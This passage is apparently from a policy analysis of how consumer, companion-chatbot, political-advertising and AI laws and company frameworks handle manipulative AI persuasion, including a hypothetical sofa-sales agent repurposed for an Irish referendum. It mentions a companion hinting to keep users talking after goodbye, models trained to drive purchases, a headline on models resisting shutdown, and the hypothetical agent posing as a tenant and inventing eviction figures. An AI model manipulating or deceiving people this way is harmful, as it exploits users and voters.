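The main federal law in the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, is much older and broader. It bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

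Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to deceptive sales claims whether a salesperson makes them or an AI model has learned to make them. Unlike Article 5 of the EU AI Act, its deception test doesn't require significant harm, so an invented discount on a cheap tent is enough. Section 5 is limited to commerce, so the FTC generally has no authority over what the same sales agent tells people when it is used to win votes.

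In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers and how the companies make money from engagement. The FTC uses such orders to gather information, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In 2026 it went further and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in October. The companies' answers could reveal what they reward in training, which outsiders can rarely find out.

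California and New York have passed laws about companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a similar safety procedure and to remind all users repeatedly that they are not talking to a human.

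New York leaves enforcement of its law to its attorney general, while California lets people who suffer an injury sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, points out that people can file such lawsuits without waiting for a regulator to act.

Whether either law applies depends on the product's purpose, and both exempt bots that a business uses only for customer service. If someone turns a companion model into a pure sales agent, the laws therefore no longer cover it, even though it keeps its skill at making people feel understood. Neither law bans rewarding a model for engagement. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that restriction. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a hint from the companion kept people talking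 after they had said goodbye. That hint would probably be legal in both states, as long as the companion disclosed that it was an AI.

An older California law comes closer to addressing the reuse of a model for another purpose. Since 2019, the state has banned the use of a bot that hides its artificial identity in order to deceive people into a purchase or influence their vote. Because the law covers both purposes, an operator can't avoid it by switching from one to the other. But the ban doesn't apply if the operator discloses that the bot is artificial, and the bot can then be as manipulative as other laws allow.

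### Why political speech is harder to regulate

Under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, governments can ban misleading advertising but have much less power over false political statements. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down an Ohio law against knowingly false claims about candidates. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material.

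There are also practical reasons to regulate commercial claims more strictly than political ones. A regulator can more easily check whether a shop has two sofas left than settle how rent control affects the supply of housing, which economists dispute. A government agency that rules on political claims may also have an interest in who wins the election. And a court can hardly let a misled voter vote again, as a shop can let a buyer return a sofa.

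The First Amendment's protection of a model's own words is less certain. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. That decision offers limited help against the reuse of commercial persuasion skills in politics, because a campaign that writes the instructions and chooses the position has a stronger claim to be speaking through the model than a company whose chatbot produces unscripted replies.

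The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, concentrates on money and data. The EU has mostly avoided judging whether political messages are true. Advertisements must carry a label that identifies the sponsor. Campaigns may use personal data to target people online only if they collected it from those people and have their explicit consent specifically for political advertising. SCL's use of consumer files would not meet these conditions. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising in the three months before a vote.

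The AI Act also classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Anyone who changes an existing system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, for example by repurposing a sales system to influence votes, takes on the legal duties of its provider. But an amendment passed in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review.

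### China's rules on humanlike AI

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft measures for services that simulate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft went further than the American laws on AI companions. It barred providers from designing services to addict users or replace human contact, and from using emotional traps to push users into unreasonable decisions. It also required providers to let users leave easily and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

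The draft also required providers to get separate consent before training a model on users' conversations. This would limit the data from which a companion could learn whom to manipulate. The American laws do not address this issue.

The draft restricted a technique only when a certain type of product used it. It would cover a companion that uses an emotional trap to sell an overpriced subscription, but it might not cover a brisk sales agent with no simulated personality. It also applied only to services offered to the public in China, so it did not protect foreigners targeted by a Chinese company's model. Such rules would also do little to stop the government itself from repurposing a companion for manipulation, because the regulator is part of the same state.

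### Capability thresholds and usage rules

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. The framework's threshold for this risk covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) described the change as part of an evidence-based effort to stay ahead of emerging risks.

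Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold "exploratory" in March 2026, when it published the manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues. It kept the threshold in version 3.1 of the framework, released on 17 April 2026. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk (2026) considers that version an improvement, but notes that it relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

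OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, rated each model's persuasiveness from low to critical, and OpenAI would not deploy a model that still rated above medium with safeguards in place. The framework is now reserved for severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle the rest through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

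OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and scams. Anthropic's September 2025 policy is narrower on politics. It replaced a ban on all campaign and lobbying content with a ban on deceptive or disruptive political uses and the targeting of voters. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, had no threshold for persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged the risk but thought the capability was not yet understood well enough to make a commitment.

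OpenAI's reasoning fits the experimental evidence fairly well, since no published study shows persuasion on the scale of a catastrophe. But removing the category also removed a threshold that obliged the company to measure a model's persuasiveness before release. The company can enforce its usage rules only after it notices that someone has broken them.

Google DeepMind's threshold is unlikely to affect most commercial persuaders. A model could defraud thousands of people, one at a time, without coming near severe harm in a high-stakes context. The threshold is also hard to apply. In Akbulut and colleagues' results, the same model did well on investment and badly on health, so a company would have to decide which result counts.

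Usage rules have an advantage in dealing with redirection because they apply to what a model is used for. A shop's assistant breaks OpenAI's policy as soon as it starts campaigning, however weak its arguments are. But usage rules bind only customers, not the company that wrote them, which can change them. They also have no effect on anyone who runs a freely available model.

### Promises about advertising

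When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that advertisements would not influence answers and that advertisers would neither see nor buy users' conversations. It also promised to keep advertisements away from sensitive topics such as mental health and politics, and not to optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend in it. The following month, Anthropic announced that Claude would stay free of advertising and that advertisers would not influence its answers. Anthropic said it would explain its reasons if it ever changed this policy. Elon Musk, by contrast, told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions.

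If a company in the United States falsely tells consumers that advertising doesn't affect its AI's answers, the FTC can treat the statement as deceptive and demand internal documents. But the FTC needs a reason to investigate, such as complaints, which misled users rarely make. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of services that the European Commission designates as very large platforms or search engines, and it gives approved researchers access to their data. Smaller shopping assistants and companion apps face neither requirement.

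A company could truthfully promise that no advertiser influences any particular answer, yet still train its answering model on records of which answers led to a purchase. The model might then learn to make people buy. A more useful promise would also exclude advertising results from the main model's training, and an auditor could check it against the training records.

### A sales agent changes hands

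A hypothetical case shows the limits of the rules. A company in California builds an agent on Qwen3-32B that sells sofas honestly and discloses that it is an AI. The company sells the model, the reward model and its customers' conversations to a political consultancy in London. A campaign in Ireland hires the consultancy to win a referendum on rents. The consultancy rewrites the agent's instructions, and the agent starts talking to Irish voters.

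| Rule | Selling sofas in California | Persuading voters in Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Applies, and the agent complies | Stops, because nobody is selling anything to the voters |
| California and New York companion laws | Exempt as customer service | Stop at the state border |
| California's bot law | Satisfied by disclosure | Stops, but would cover a vote in California |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Does not reach purely Californian sales | Applies, but significant harm is hard to show |
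| AI Act, disclosure | Does not reach purely Californian sales | Applies |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Do not apply | Apply from December 2027 |
| EU political advertising rules | Do not apply | Probably apply |
| Digital Fairness Act, if adopted | Would cover sales to EU consumers only | Would not apply, because voters are not customers |
| China's draft measures | Do not apply | Do not apply |
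| OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage rules | Do not apply to Qwen | Do not apply to Qwen |

None of these rules forbids selling the model. California's privacy law may give the sofa buyers a right to object to the sale of their data, but the weights sent to London would still contain the skill the model learned from those buyers. The seller could ban political use in the contract, but only the seller could enforce the ban, and only if it learned of a violation.

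The AI Act applies to the consultancy even if it stays in London because, as Faegre Drinker explains, the Act covers foreign businesses whose AI outputs are used in the EU. The consultancy must make sure voters know they are talking to an AI. The political advertising rules probably require it to name the campaign that is paying. If the agent asks a voter about their rent and uses the answer to choose its next argument, the consultancy may also need that voter's explicit consent. British data protection law also applies to the consultancy, as it did to SCL. Britain's advertising code does not cover the agent's claims, because it exempts claims meant to influence voters.

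The consultancy can obey all these rules and still run a persuasive agent that leaves out every inconvenient fact about rents. If it breaks them by having the agent pose as a worried tenant and invent eviction figures, regulators could prove a breach of the disclosure duty much more easily than a breach of the ban on manipulation, because they need only show that the agent hid that it was an AI. They would still have to find private conversations that no outsider can see and collect a fine from a company that may own nothing in the EU, and the referendum would probably be over before they finished.

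The result would change if the sofa company had rented a model from OpenAI. Political campaigning would break OpenAI's usage policies wherever the voters lived, and OpenAI could cut the consultancy off within hours, without proving harm to anyone. None of the laws in the table works that fast, but OpenAI would have to notice the campaign and want to act. If the consultancy instead bought fake reviews or sold the Irish voters worthless rent insurance, consumer law would apply again, because a business would be trading with consumers.
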